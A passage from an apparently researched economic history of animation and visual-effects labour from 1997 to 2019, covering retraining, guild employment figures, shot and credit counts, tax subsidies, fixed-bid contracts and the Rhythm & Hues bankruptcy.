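Among animators, skill at drawing could be a disadvantage. Koch had switched to computer animation fairly easily, he thought because he had always approached animation technically. He expected people who solved problems by drawing to struggle until they no longer had to think about the computer. Those who got through it did well. Daly and Gladstone both said that former hand-drawn animators brought unusual artistry to computer animation, though both worked for a studio that had publicly committed to retraining.

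Someone who had never used a computer could need more than ten weeks of intensive training at DreamWorks, and often a year or more of work before the tools felt natural. Disney set aside $1 million for retraining in 2002. If that budget had included wages, it would have paid about 45 people for ten weeks at the 2001 median wage, or $22,000 each. Artists who had already lost their jobs had to find the time and money elsewhere, and by about 2004 Koch noticed that fewer employers would hire people who still needed training.

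### The guild recovers

The guild's membership had fallen before Disney made its largest cuts. In about 2000, Sito told the Los Angeles Business Journal that membership had dropped from 2,700 in 1998 to 1,700, a loss of 37 per cent, even though animation production was at an all-time high. Studios were buying cheaper programmes from Asia and hiring freelancers instead of permanent staff. Most of the companies that had set up hand-drawn feature units to compete with Disney had also failed to make them work. Pixar had released only three features by then, so computer animation is unlikely to have been the main cause.

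From 2008, The Animation Guild published the number of people working at studios under its contracts. The figures up to 2013 come from the guild, and the last comes from Hulett's *Current Guild Stats* (2015).

| Date | People employed |
| --- | --- |
| end of 2008 | 2,376 |
| end of 2009 | 2,545 |
| end of 2010 | 2,698 |
| end of 2011 | 2,622 |
| end of 2012 | 2,741 |
| end of 2013 | 2,924 |
| December 2015 | 3,418 |

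Guild membership includes people who are out of work. *Who's Working in What Classifications* (The Animation Guild, 2010) reports close to 3,000 active members in May 2010, of whom 2,617, or about 87 per cent, were working. If the same share of the 2,700 members was working in 1998, about 2,350 had jobs, and employment was back to that level by the end of 2008. If nearly all of them were working, which is plausible in a boom, employment did not return to its 1998 level until the end of 2010.

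Computer-animated features led the first part of the recovery. The Animation Guild's *Employment and Employment Distribution* (2008) reported that DreamWorks, Disney and ImageMovers Digital all added staff during 2008, while five of the seven television studios the guild tracked shrank. Hulett estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of DreamWorks jobs were in computer animation. By 2013 DreamWorks was cutting staff, but television was busy enough to push total employment to a record. Los Angeles television studios mostly employed people to draw storyboards and designs before the animation itself went overseas, so some of the new jobs were for people who could draw.

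Part of the increase may have come from existing jobs newly covered by the guild, which negotiated a contract for Nickelodeon's computer animation staff in 2013.

The totals also don't show what happened to individuals. In 2010, with employment above 2,600, the guild noted that artists with twenty years' experience in hand-drawn animation were finding it harder to get work. A new graduate hired to light scenes at DreamWorks offset a lost clean-up job in the statistics without helping the artist who had lost it. An artist who was 45 in 1998 would have been 59 when the number of jobs rose above 2,700 and stayed there.

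Animation World Network's *Moving Forward in the Wake of Disney Orlando Closure* gives the fullest account of what happened to one group of laid-off artists, those at Disney's Florida studio. Disney paid them for three months after it closed the studio in January 2004, and recruiters from Pixar, DreamWorks and ILM came to Orlando. Some artists moved to California, Canada or India, a few without their families. Disney offered some supervisors and technical staff one-year jobs in Los Angeles, often without paying for the move. Others started small studios, one of which closed after five months. Many of those who stayed in Florida for personal reasons found work outside animation, and clean-up artists had the fewest choices. Troy Gustafson, an effects animator who had spent 13 years at Disney, was working in Wisconsin in 2006, drawing for a home builder who had started a cartoon studio.

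## More effects in every film, 1997 to 2019

While animated features were employing fewer people to draw, live-action films were crediting more people. Follows studied the 200 highest-grossing films in American cinemas each year, 4,000 films in all, and found that the average crew grew from 350 people in 1997 to 620 in 2016. Credits for planning and shooting rose by 53 per cent, while credits for post-production, which turns the footage into a finished film and includes most visual effects, rose by 129 per cent.

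If those two groups made up the whole crew, post-production had about 110 people in 1997 and 250 in 2016, and accounted for just over half of the 270 extra names. The true share will be a little different because Follows put some roles, such as accountants and medics, in a separate category.

### The departments that grew and the ones that shrank

In *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, Follows studied 7,905 features that reached North American cinemas between 2000 and 2018 and found that visual effects grew faster than any other department. The average film of 2018 credited four times as many visual effects workers as the average film of 2000, and the four fastest-growing job titles were all in visual effects. Follows counted credits per film because cinemas were also showing more films each year. The total number of visual effects credits therefore grew more than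 fourfold.

A few very large films accounted for much of this work. Follows's *Which are the largest departments on a movie set* covers 8,095 live-action films from 2000 to 2019. The average crew rose from 185 to 335 people, but half of the films credited fewer than 168. About 1 per cent of the films, 92 in all, accounted for a tenth of all the credits. Marvel Studios, which makes superhero films, alone accounted for 4 per cent between 2007 and 2018.

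Among the 200 top-earning films, physical special effects was the only department that shrank. In the wider sample, credits fell most for optical effects, colour timing (adjusting the colours of a film print in the laboratory) and negative handling. Credits for film loaders, who put the film in the cameras, also fell. ILM, the largest employer in optical effects, had retired its optical printers by about 1993, so the fall in optical credits after 2000 was the last stage of the trade's decline.

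The decline of physical effects did not reach the biggest productions. Neil Corbould, who won Oscars for *Gladiator* and *Gravity*, remembers a special effects crew of 15 or 20 on *Superman*, and says in VFX Voice's *High demand streaming tight schedules mark industry growth* that a film of that size now has 80 or 90. About 25 years earlier, a visual effects supervisor had told him that physical effects had five years left. The average could still fall if ordinary films created rain or gunfire by computer instead of hiring a crew, though Follows doesn't break the figures down by budget.

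A job title can also disappear while the job continues. The credit "Stunts" became rarer after 2000 while "Stunt Performer" became much more common, and Follows thinks this was a change in crediting etiquette more than in hiring. Renaming can't explain the loss of optical printing and negative handling credits, because the physical film those jobs worked with had gone.

### From 50 shots to 2,600

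For *Terminator 2* (1991), ILM planned to make 45 or 50 shots by computer and had conventional backups ready for nearly all of them. Dennis Muren, who supervised the work, told Turner (1991) that he at first expected to complete only a third of the shots digitally. He thought ILM might make 175 digital composites that year across five films. By 2018, a single film had 15 times that many effects shots.

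The table draws on Turner, Computer Graphics World's *The Jurassic Age* (2018), VFXWorld's *'Revenge of the Sith'*, Time, fxguide's *VFX roll call for The Avengers (updated)* and VFX Voice's *How the AVENGERS Movies Impacted, and United, the World of Visual Effects* (2019).

| Film | Effects shots | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 45 to 50, computer shots only | Turner |
| *Jurassic Park* (1993) | 52, computer shots only | Computer Graphics World |
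| *The Lost World: Jurassic Park* (1997) | 190 | Computer Graphics World |
| *The Phantom Menace* (1999) | 1,980 | VFXWorld |
| *Jurassic Park III* (2001) | 406 | Computer Graphics World |
| *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* (2004) | 1,000 | Time |
| *Revenge of the Sith* (2005) | 2,151 | VFXWorld |
| *Iron Man* (2008) | about 1,000 | VFX Voice |
| *The Avengers* (2012) | about 2,200 | fxguide |
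| *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018) | 2,623 | VFX Voice |
| *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) | 2,496 | VFX Voice |

The early counts leave out shots that ILM made without computer graphics, so the growth looks larger than it was. About 85 of the 190 effects shots in *The Lost World* contained computer-generated dinosaurs, and that figure is fairer to compare with the 52 in *Jurassic Park*. The original *Star Wars* had about 365 effects shots in 1977, and the 1999 *Star Wars* film had more than five times as many.

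After that the *Star Wars* count stopped rising. Guinness World Records' *Most visual effects shots in a Star Wars film* gives 2,200 for both the 2002 and 2005 films, 2,100 for *The Force Awakens* (2015) and 1,700 for *Rogue One* (2016). A film's total number of shots also limits how many effects shots it can have. ILM's *Avengers: Infinity War* reports that the film had just over 2,700 shots, all but 80 of them with visual effects.

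This resembles the full closets in Bessen's account of cotton, but the studios got around it by putting more into each shot. Dan DeLeeuw, who supervised the effects on the last two *Avengers* films, said in Computer Graphics World's *'Avengers: Endgame' A VFX Wonder* that the second had about 200 fewer shots, but that their length and complexity "far exceed anything we've ever done". One shot of two armies colliding lasts 45 seconds and is mostly computer-generated.

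Most films had far fewer visual effects credits than *The Avengers*. Even the 50 highest-grossing films of each year from 1994 to 2013 averaged 156 per film, according to Follows, about a tenth as many.

### More shots, or more people on each shot?

Visual effects crews grew between *The Avengers* and *Infinity War*, two films in the same series, although each film divided its effects among about 15 companies. Follows counted 1,514 visual effects credits on *The Avengers*. *Infinity War* has 2,659, the most for any film, according to Guinness World Records' *Most visual effects credits for a movie*.

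| | *The Avengers* (2012) | *Infinity War* (2018) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects shots | 2,200 | 2,623 | +19% |
| Visual effects credits | 1,514 | 2,659 | +76% |
| Credits per shot | 0.69 | 1.01 | +47% |

Together, the two increases multiply to about 1.76 (1.19 × 1.47). With the same number of people per shot as in 2012, *Infinity War* would have credited 1,805 people, 291 more than *The Avengers*. The other 854 added names, three-quarters of the increase, come from having more people per shot.

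Some of that increase may be due to how long after each film's release the credits were counted. Both counts rely on IMDb, where uncredited artists can add themselves later. Guinness counted in January 2024, nearly six years after *Infinity War* opened, while Follows counted much sooner after *The Avengers*. Many artists can go uncredited. Follows heard that studios commonly allow an effects house 40 names, however many people worked on the film.

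The number of people per shot also depends heavily on what is in the shot. Post Magazine's *Cover Story* (2012) reports that ILM's crew on *The Avengers* reached 250 people and made over 700 shots, roughly one person for every three shots. Weta Digital, in New Zealand, had about 500 people at its peak for just under 400 shots, or five people for every four shots. Weta's share included a fight on a mountain top with many shots made entirely by computer. Weta therefore had about three and a half times as many people per shot as ILM, a much larger difference than the 47 per cent between the two films. A few more sequences like the mountain-top fight could account for the whole increase, even if each kind of shot took as long as before.

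Credits don't record how long each person worked, so they can't show how total hours changed. If people worked an average of six months on *The Avengers* and four on *Infinity War*, the totals would be 757 and 886 person-years, or 0.34 person-years per shot for both films. The 76 per cent rise in names would then mean only 17 per cent more work. If the average was six months on both films, the work would have grown by 76 per cent.

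Screen Rant says the effects in *Terminator 2* occupied 35 people for ten months and took 25 "man-years". Those two numbers roughly agree, and Muren also gave Turner a figure of about 35 artists. At 2,000 hours a year, 25 man-years is about 1,000 hours a shot. However, the source is a film-trivia article that doesn't specify exactly which work the total covers. The shots were also the hardest anyone had then attempted with a computer.

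### Where the saved time went

Some effects became quicker to make. Lola Visual Effects aged a character for *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) and used a similar method on another character in *Endgame*. DeLeeuw told VFX Voice that work that took months on the earlier film took weeks on the later one. Simon Rosenthal, an executive at the effects company Method Studios, told the magazine that producers were using more effects because studios could work faster. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the shot counts are consistent with his claim.

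These quantities aren't enough to calculate the elasticity of demand, which also requires prices. The price of a shot of fixed difficulty is very hard to track because the difficulty of shots keeps changing. It is possible, however, to trace how directors and effects houses used the time.

Some of the added effects work went into shots that nobody could have made before. George Lucas said he would never have attempted the *Star Wars* prequels without digital technology. Before *The Phantom Menace*, the largest computer-generated crowd ILM had managed was 18 aliens in *Mars Attacks!*, the limit of what its animation software could load. Lucas's script called for scenes with hundreds of thousands of characters, so ILM had to develop a new method using motion capture and simulation. No puppeteers had been doing this work, so the digital crowds did not replace any. Follows believes that the vast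 majority of modern visual effects are likewise new and do not replace physical ones, though he offers no count.

Revisions took up more of the time. In 1991 Muren had found computer graphics less flexible than models, which he could repaint or pick up and redesign. "To make a change is a big deal," he told Turner, and his team followed the storyboards almost to the letter. Twenty years later the situation had reversed. Jeffrey Ford, one of the two editors of *The Avengers*, re-cut every effects shot as it came in, and he said an effects film had to stay open to changes "until the very last minute". Weta had built its digital sets in enough detail that it could replace finished shots with new ones that had wilder action and camera moves.

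On *Endgame*, Marvel asked Weta to replace the set for the final battle with a digital one, which Weta filled with rubble and wrecked cars. A construction crew and then digital artists therefore worked on the same battlefield. The reveal of the first heroes to arrive through a portal went through several revisions. befores & afters' *Down to the wire* (2020) reports that the team finished the effects with two and a half weeks to spare. A revision adds hours without adding a shot, so it raises hours per shot in the employment identity and can cancel out the hours saved by better software.

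Studios also needed to outdo earlier films. Tim Alexander, the effects supervisor on *Jurassic World* (2015), said that everyone had seen dinosaur films over and over, and that the main challenge was to find something fresh. For the opening of *Revenge of the Sith*, Lucas wanted ILM to go beyond the air battles it had made for *Pearl Harbor*. The final battle of *Endgame* needed 47 leading characters in digital form. When every large studio can hire the same effects houses, a faster tool gives none of them a lasting advantage in spectacle. A studio that used the tool only to save money, and kept making the same kind of effects, would risk its films looking dated.

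Higher-resolution images also took more labour and machine time. Doubling both the lines in an image and the pixels in each line quadruples the number of pixels to calculate. In 1991, Muren was under pressure to work at 2,500 lines or more. He chose the lowest resolution that looked good enough on a cinema screen, because higher resolution slowed everything down and left time for fewer tests and shots.

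By 2012 ILM was adding much more detail. To build a digital New York for *The Avengers*, it sent four photographers to the city for almost eight weeks, and they took nearly 275,000 photographs. Artists then painted out the trees and cars and replaced them with digital ones. They also replaced every window with one that had moving reflections and a room behind it. However, added detail does not always require more labour. Weta wrote a tool for *Endgame* that made facial expressions more complex with no extra effort from the animators.

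### Jobs that had not existed

Digital effects also created tasks. The best documented is previsualisation, or "previs", in which artists make rough animated versions of a scene before filming to work out the action and camera positions. Follows found previs credits on 3.6 per cent of films in 2000, 10.3 per cent in 2010 and 13.6 per cent in 2019. The number of previs credits more than quadrupled between 2010 and 2019, growing faster than the number of films using previs, because directors went from planning a couple of shots this way to planning long sequences or whole films.

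According to American Cinematographer's *The (Pre-) Vision of Star Wars*, 12 artists made over 6,500 trial shots for *Revenge of the Sith*, three for every effects shot in the finished film. Each artist usually completed two or three trial shots a day, but one spent three weeks on a single battle.

Previs adds a cost, but it can also prevent waste by letting a director reject a rough version before anyone makes an expensive one. ILM set up a layout department on the same film for a similar reason. Animators had often received shots whose camera positions didn't fit the rest of the sequence and had to send them back, and the new department caught these mistakes first. ILM also had a team of five or ten people who simulated cloth, hair and breaking objects, which had been part of the animators' job on the 1999 film.

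Partway through the work, the previs artists switched to computers with faster processors, which cut their production time roughly in half. This one saving went to the artists rather than to their employer or into the film. Their supervisor said they "were able to start going home on time".

### Fewer American employees, at higher pay

US government figures do not show a fourfold increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) put the number of "multi-media artists and animators" at 31,120. In May 2020 the Bureau counted 26,460 "special effects artists and animators", 15 per cent fewer. The table converts 2000 pay into 2020 dollars using the consumer price index.

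| | 2000 | 2000, in 2020 dollars | May 2020 | Real change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pay | $44,650 | $67,100 | $88,080 | +31% |
| Median pay | $41,130 | $61,800 | $77,700 | +26% |
| A tenth earned less than | $23,740 | $35,700 | $42,390 | +19% |
| A tenth earned more than | $70,560 | $106,100 | $142,750 | +35% |

Without the correction, mean pay appears to have nearly doubled. About half of that apparent rise is inflation.

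The fall in employment is less certain than the rise in pay. Each headcount has a standard error of about 5 per cent, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 8,900 jobs. The definition also narrowed. In 2000 it covered people who made special effects, animation "or other visual images", but by 2020 it no longer included the last phrase. The pandemic had also shut down filming by May 2020, which may have lowered the later count.

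Two estimates 20 years apart don't show what happened in between, and the decline was probably not steady. In Los Angeles, employment under Animation Guild contracts rose by 44 per cent between the end of 2008 and December 2015.

Multiplying jobs by mean pay gives a rough US payroll of $2.1 billion in 2000, in 2020 dollars, and $2.3 billion in 2020. Payroll rose about 12 per cent while the number of jobs fell 15 per cent. Strong demand for skilled artists is one possible reason. Games companies wanted many of the same skills, and software publishers paid an average of $87,840 in 2020.

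But average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. If five artists earn $40,000 and five earn $80,000, and the five lower-paid jobs move abroad, the average rises from $60,000 to $80,000. The bureau's figures don't track individuals, so they can't be used to distinguish this effect from actual raises. In the guild's surveys, computer animators' real pay in Los Angeles fell by 30 per cent between 1997 and 2008, so the national gains either came mostly after 2008 or went to people in other jobs and places.

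### How credits could multiply without American jobs

The credits and the government estimates can both be right because they cover different groups of workers. A film's credits include people who worked on it in any country, and effects work was moving abroad throughout the period. On *The Avengers*, ILM had 250 people based in San Francisco and Weta had 500 in Wellington, so two-thirds of the people in the two largest crews were outside the United States.

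One person can also collect several credits. Follows found in *What percentage of film crew only work on one film* that just under two-thirds of visual effects workers had more than one credit between 2000 and 2019, while 51 per cent of all crew members had only one. If artists spend less time on each film and move to the next one sooner, the number of credits rises without any increase in headcount.

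The number of Americans working can fall even when credits quadruple. Suppose, as an invented example, that credits rise from 1,000 to 4,000 while the American share falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. American credits then rise only from 900 to 1,200. If the average artist also goes from working on two films a year to three, the number of Americans working falls from 450 to 400.

Visual effects credits and the bureau's estimates also cover different people. The credits include programmers and production coordinators, whom the bureau counts under other headings, and self-employed freelancers, whom it leaves out. Most of the people the bureau did count in 2020 worked outside film and video. The 2000 estimate has no breakdown by industry, so film employment could have risen while other industries cut jobs, or fallen by much more than 15 per cent.

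## Subsidies, fixed bids and bankruptcies, 1997 to 2019

In the 1990s studios began taking live-action filming from California to Canada and Britain, where exchange rates and tax incentives made it cheaper. Effects work stayed in California for several years because being close to the studios helped effects houses win contracts. Fast data connections ended that advantage in the 2000s, according to *The State of the Global Visual Effects Industry 2013*, a Visual Effects Society paper that drew on interviews with people from studios and effects houses.

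A digital artist in Vancouver or Mumbai can work on an exact copy of a scanned frame while the director comments by video from Los Angeles, whereas an optical printer operator needed the film in the room. A few California companies had once dominated the business with software they wrote themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fade out for visual effects* (2011), but by 2011 anyone could buy programs that did much of the same work. An artist's workstation cost about a tenth of what it once had. Hundreds of colleges taught visual effects and produced more qualified graduates each year than the industry could hire.

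### What a tax credit is worth

British Columbia, the province that includes Vancouver, repays film companies part of what they spend on local wages. One tax credit applies to wages across the whole production, and another adds to it for digital animation and effects. The Government of British Columbia's *Income Tax Act* (1996), as later amended, sets the rates.

| From | Basic credit | Effects credit | Total for effects wages |
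| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1998 | 11% | none | 11% |
| April 2003 | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| January 2005 | 18% | 15% | 33% |
| January 2008 | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| March 2010 | 33% | 17.5% | 50.5% |

The Government of British Columbia pays the credit in cash if the company owes no tax, and foreign producers can claim it.

Suppose a studio gives a Vancouver effects house a $10 million contract in 2012, and $7 million of that pays the wages of local residents. The rest goes to rent, computers and profit, which do not qualify for the tax credit.

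credit = $7 million × 0.505 = $3.535 million

cost to the studio = $10 million − $3.535 million = $6.465 million

If wages make up half of the contract, the saving is about $2.5 million, and if they make up 80 per cent, it is about $4 million. These savings, 25 to 40 per cent of the contract, are close to what companies in California reported. Jeff Barnes, co-owner of the effects house CafeFX, told the Los Angeles Times that when he bid just enough to break even, clients would reply that Canada, Britain or Australia could do the work for 20 to 40 per cent less.

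Scott Ross, who had run Digital Domain, told Curtin and Sanson (2017), in *Voices of Labor*, a book of interviews with film workers, that the studio keeps the subsidy and effects houses in subsidised cities get none of it. A Los Angeles house with the same costs and no subsidy would have to bid $6.465 million to match the Vancouver price. If the work cost $9.5 million, the house would lose about $3 million.

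The scheme also affects where artists live. It covers only people who were residents at the end of the previous year, so a studio usually receives nothing for an artist who arrives in March until the following year. After that, the studio receives $40,400 of public money for an effects artist on $80,000 a year.

Other governments could outbid British Columbia. Daniel Lay, an effects artist who campaigned against subsidies, said Montreal matched Vancouver's rate and added 25 per cent of costs other than labour. On the $10 million contract, that would give the studio another $750,000. Lay said jobs were already moving from Vancouver to Montreal.

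### Where the jobs went

The Visual Effects Society complained that there were few figures on the size of the workforce and that most of them were guesses. The surviving counts come from different years and cover different groups, so they can't show how fast each city grew.

The best estimate for a whole city is for Vancouver. In about 2014 Dusty Kelly, an official of the local film technicians' union, counted more than 30 companies there and estimated that they employed 1,500 to 2,000 people, including some animators. Los Angeles companies had begun opening branches in the city in the second half of the 2000s. Digital Domain eventually had 300 to 400 people making film effects in Vancouver and about 150 still doing so in Los Angeles. Employment could also fall quickly, as it did when Sony's effects company, Imageworks, cut its Vancouver animation staff from 300 to about 80.

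Weta, in New Zealand, had a crew of about 500 on *The Avengers*. London's companies had grown on a long run of regular work, which let them keep their crews together. VFX Voice reports that until about 2010 visitors from Hollywood asked whether a London company could make a sequence, and afterwards asked what it would cost.

Los Angeles County lost more than 1,000 jobs in effects and post-production in the decade to 2011, according to state figures in the Los Angeles Times. Effects jobs there paid $75,000 to $150,000 a year. Illusion Arts, with nearly 20 people, closed in 2009 after 26 years. Asylum, which had made a submarine battle for *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, closed in 2010 and laid off nearly 100 people. CafeFX closed in December 2010. It had employed as many as 175 people a year earlier, mostly in Santa Maria, outside the county.

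Foreign competition probably doesn't account for all 1,000 lost jobs, because post-production includes film laboratories and negative cutting, where digital methods were eliminating work anyway. The Vancouver estimate alone exceeds the whole Los Angeles loss, so the jobs abroad can't all have moved from California. Studios were also ordering far more effects.

### The work that went to India

A studio could also save money without a subsidy by sending simpler tasks to countries with low wages. *VFX Labor Unrest Points to Broader Trends in Hollywood* (Curtin, 2018) gives the examples of wire removal and basic compositing, which could go to a garage in Los Angeles or a small shop in Chennai. Studios told the Visual Effects Society that they regarded such work as a commodity because many companies could do it equally well. Rotoscoping and converting films to 3D suited outsourcing for the same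 reason. Both require a lot of careful outlining, and a supervisor on another continent can easily check the outlines.

Digital tools turned wire removal into a business in the 1990s, and within about 15 years the work moved to cheaper places.

It is less clear how far India could undercut subsidised cities on difficult work. The Visual Effects Society said Indian and Chinese labour cost much less than even subsidised labour elsewhere. Ross said people had expected India and China to take the business, but that subsidies let him get better prices in London than in Mumbai. The Society and Ross may have had different work in mind. Low wages save the most on tasks that need little training or supervision, while a studio making a digital lead character will pay more for a team that has done it before.

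### How revisions turn a profit into a loss

An effects house usually agrees to a price before filming starts, based on a description of each shot. Under this fixed bid, the house pays for any extra hours the work needs.

Suppose a house takes a contract for 500 shots at $10 million. It expects to spend $9.5 million, or $19,000 a shot, and make a 5 per cent profit. Then the director changes his mind about some finished shots, and the house has to remake them from the beginning.

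| Shots remade | Total cost | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $9.5 million | $500,000 profit |
| 10 | $9.69 million | $310,000 profit |
| 26 | $9.994 million | $6,000 profit |
| 50 | $10.45 million | $450,000 loss |
| 100 | $11.4 million | $1.4 million loss |

An effects house that has to remake one shot in 19 loses its entire profit. Constant re-cutting, as on *The Avengers*, could easily force it to redo that much work.

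If the client asks for work outside the agreed description, the house can submit a change order and charge for it. Curtin writes that contracts never provide for overruns, but the Visual Effects Society, which interviewed both sides, describes change orders as a standard right that houses are afraid to use. Houses gave examples of studios taking work away after a house objected to changes. Others had waited weeks or months for an answer to a change order, or had heard the client promise to "make it up next time".

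Digital Domain's work on *Titanic* shows the risk of fixed bids. By Ross's account, the company estimated the effects at $27 million, but the director, James Cameron, who was also its chairman, had budgeted about $18 million and said he would otherwise take the film to ILM. Digital Domain took the job. Cameron then delivered his footage late, which forced the artists into heavy overtime, and the company's three-person operating committee voted two to one against billing the studio for the overtime. The job brought Digital Domain, one of the film's main suppliers, close to insolvency, although the film revived demand for effects in 1998. Ross cast the losing vote and later fell out with Cameron, so this is one side of the story.

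The alternative is cost-plus pricing, in which the studio pays the actual cost plus a fee. Remaking 50 shots would then cost the studio $950,000 and the effects house nothing. Studios object that a house paid this way has little reason to work efficiently and could win the job with an estimate it knew was too low. Some effects houses also preferred fixed bids, which can be quite profitable when the client knows what it wants. One client said houses that failed to enforce a clear contract had only themselves to blame. The client was partly right, since many houses tracked their costs poorly and some left the artists who would do the work out of the estimate.

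### Rhythm & Hues

Rhythm & Hues, an effects company founded in 1987 and based in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, offered pay and benefits well above the industry norm. By early 2013 it had 718 employees in the Los Angeles area, according to ETCentric's *Another Visual Effects Company Bankrupt* (2013), and 1,600 worldwide, according to BCBusiness. It was the main effects house for *Life of Pi* (2012). Three-quarters of the film's shots used effects, and it took more than $600 million in cinemas.

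More than 500 artists worked on those effects. Curtin gives their locations as percentages, and the table applies these to a round 500.

| City | Share | Artists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 53% | 265 |
| Hyderabad | 20% | 100 |
| Mumbai | 17% | 85 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 7% | 35 |
| Vancouver | 3% | 15 |

The Indian magazine Open separately reported almost 100 artists in Hyderabad, which supports the estimate. India supplied more than a third of the crew.

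The company had been taking in about $90 million a year from big films for Fox and Universal. In 2012 both studios cut back on such films, and its revenue from studio films fell to $18 million. Its profit margin of only 3 to 5 per cent had left it with almost no reserves. At Curtin's average effects salary of $89,000, its Los Angeles staff would have cost about $64 million a year, so a 4 per cent profit on $90 million would have paid them for about three weeks.

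Follows (2025), in *When was the Visual Effects business not in crisis?*, says that the company had "a full slate of work" and blames late payments, high overheads and unsustainable contracts. A full slate is hard to reconcile with an 80 per cent fall in studio revenue, unless much of the work was on hold. Dave Rand, an artist on *Life of Pi*, said the problem was that studios postponed films while the company went on paying 700 people.

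Animation Magazine's *Rhythm & Hues Declares Bankruptcy* reported that a plan to sell Rhythm & Hues to Prime Focus, an Indian competitor, had fallen through. On 11 February 2013 the studio filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or finds a buyer. It laid off 254 people in Los Angeles, 35 per cent of its staff there, and was having trouble paying the others.

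Two weeks later, *Life of Pi* won the Oscar for visual effects while about 400 effects workers protested outside. ACM SIGGRAPH reported that one of their signs read "Mom, do we have to move again?" When the supervisor Bill Westenhofer began to mention the company's difficulties in his speech, the orchestra played the theme from *Jaws* over him and the sound cut out. He finished his remarks backstage, where he said it was ironic that effects companies were struggling while effects films dominated the box office, according to KPCC's *After Rhythm & Hues*.

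Prana Studios, backed by Bollywood investors, bought the company. Steve Kaplan, an organiser for the Animation Guild, later told Curtin and Sanson that about 80 people were left in El Segundo. That was almost 90 per cent fewer than the 718 before the bankruptcy.

Prashant Buyyala, who had managed the Indian branch, put much of the blame on subsidies. He said that if a rival bid $10 million and the studio got $3 million back from a government, Rhythm & Hues had to bid $7 million for the same work. Kaplan thought that the company's founder, John Hughes, had overextended it. Both explanations are plausible and connected, because a company that opened foreign branches to compete on price also had to pay for them when work was scarce. But losing $72 million in revenue would have bankrupted a company with such small profits even without subsidies.

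Digital Domain had filed for bankruptcy the previous September. According to SIGGRAPH, the documentary *Life After Pi* counted 21 large effects companies that closed or filed for bankruptcy between 2003 and 2013, about one every six months. The count is a measure of risk but a poor guide to employment, because Digital Domain and Rhythm & Hues both continued under new owners and the count leaves out companies that opened.

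### The attempt to tax subsidised effects

Lay wanted to use American trade law against the subsidies. If a foreign government subsidises a product and the imports injure an American industry, the United States can impose a countervailing duty, an import tax that cancels the subsidy. Lay and Ross formed a group called ADAPT to seek such a duty for visual effects.

In his example, $10 million of effects work from British Columbia earned a $6 million subsidy and would face a $6 million duty. The province's credits alone could not have provided that much, since they would reach only $5.05 million even if the whole contract were spent on local wages. But a duty of $3.5 million, the saving in the earlier example, would still have removed the studio's reason to send the work there.

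These duties apply to goods, but the studios said they were buying a service. Lay's group found a counterargument in a patent dispute over computer models of dental braces sent to the United States from Pakistan. In that case, the studios' own trade association had argued that digital files were goods, because it wanted stronger protection against film piracy. Lay reasoned that if a pirated film was a good, an effects shot was too.

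ADAPT needed about $1 million for two years of legal work. It asked California's legislature, which had just passed a $300 million film subsidy, and got verbal support but no money. Many of the artists who might have contributed were out of work. The group dissolved in January 2015. Curtin and Sanson say it dropped a lawsuit, but by Lay's account it ran out of money before it could bring the case. So nobody tested whether the argument would work for visual effects. Even a victory would not have affected subsidies from other American states.

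### Overtime, moving house and the missing union

In May 2013 the effects supervisor Scott Squires ran an online survey of working conditions that drew more than 600 responses. According to the Visual Effects Society:

- 38 per cent said they received all the overtime pay they were due, and another 38 per cent received none.
- 37 per cent had health insurance through their work, while about 60 per cent were highly or very highly concerned about cover.
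- Nearly a third said that having to move for work was a significant problem for them and their families.

The survey was not scientific. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be better. But the complaints match other accounts. The society describes 80-hour weeks without overtime pay. A person who works 80 hours for 40 hours' wages earns half the agreed hourly rate and does the work of two people, so the house needs to hire fewer people.

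Kaplan said that commercials, which made up much of the work left in Los Angeles, offered contracts of six to eight weeks. Work on a large film could last a year or two but was often in another country. He knew people whose pay had dropped from $75 an hour to $55, and others whose pay had dropped to $40 or less. One friend who was in demand earned $50 an hour but was out of work for three or four months a year. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about $74,000 a year, compared with $104,000 for a full year of work.

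Most animators in Los Angeles had a union because the Animation Guild already had contracts with Disney and other large employers, which covered any artist who took a job there. Before digital effects, many effects workers had also belonged to unions, as prop makers or camera crew. Digital artists didn't fit those categories, and they worked for independent companies that had never signed a union contract. Many were in their twenties when the business grew quickly in the 1990s and saw little need for a union.

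Organising effects artists later was difficult. In about 2006 the effects crew employed directly by the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in Vancouver got a union contract, but producers then began to subcontract such work to outside companies, as the agreement allowed. At Rhythm & Hues, artists had turned down a union out of loyalty to Hughes. By the time enough of them signed cards asking for one, the company was in bankruptcy and the union had no employer to bargain with.

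Owners also worried about the cost. Kaplan mentioned health and pension contributions of $8 an hour for each employee, which is 16 per cent of wages for an artist on $50 an hour. If wages are 60 per cent of a house's revenue, contributions at that rate would be nearly 10 per cent of revenue, about twice a typical profit. Houses that already provided benefits would face a smaller increase, and Kaplan said the guild could offer cheaper contracts to small companies. But a house that had to raise its prices would risk losing work to a city without a union.

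### Why more work did not mean better earnings

Studios and governments had reasonable arguments for subsidies. Chris deFaria of Warner Bros. told the Los Angeles Times that effects could cost over $50 million on a major film, so rebates were "impossible to ignore". Studios also told the Visual Effects Society that their profits across all films were modest, since hits had to pay for failures. In Vancouver, subsidies gave people work near home, and some artists liked having an alternative to Los Angeles. The Visual Effects Society asked California to offer larger incentives. If lower prices led studios to order more shots, some of the subsidised jobs were new rather than moved from California.

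The argument against subsidies is that the industry might leave when they end, as its quick shift towards Montreal suggests. The society also cites studies finding that incentives do not benefit local taxpayers.

Subsidies do much more to explain where the work went than why profits were low. Margins had been about as thin in the 1990s, before British Columbia had any tax credit for effects work. Subsidised houses did not make large profits either, because studios could make them bid against each other.

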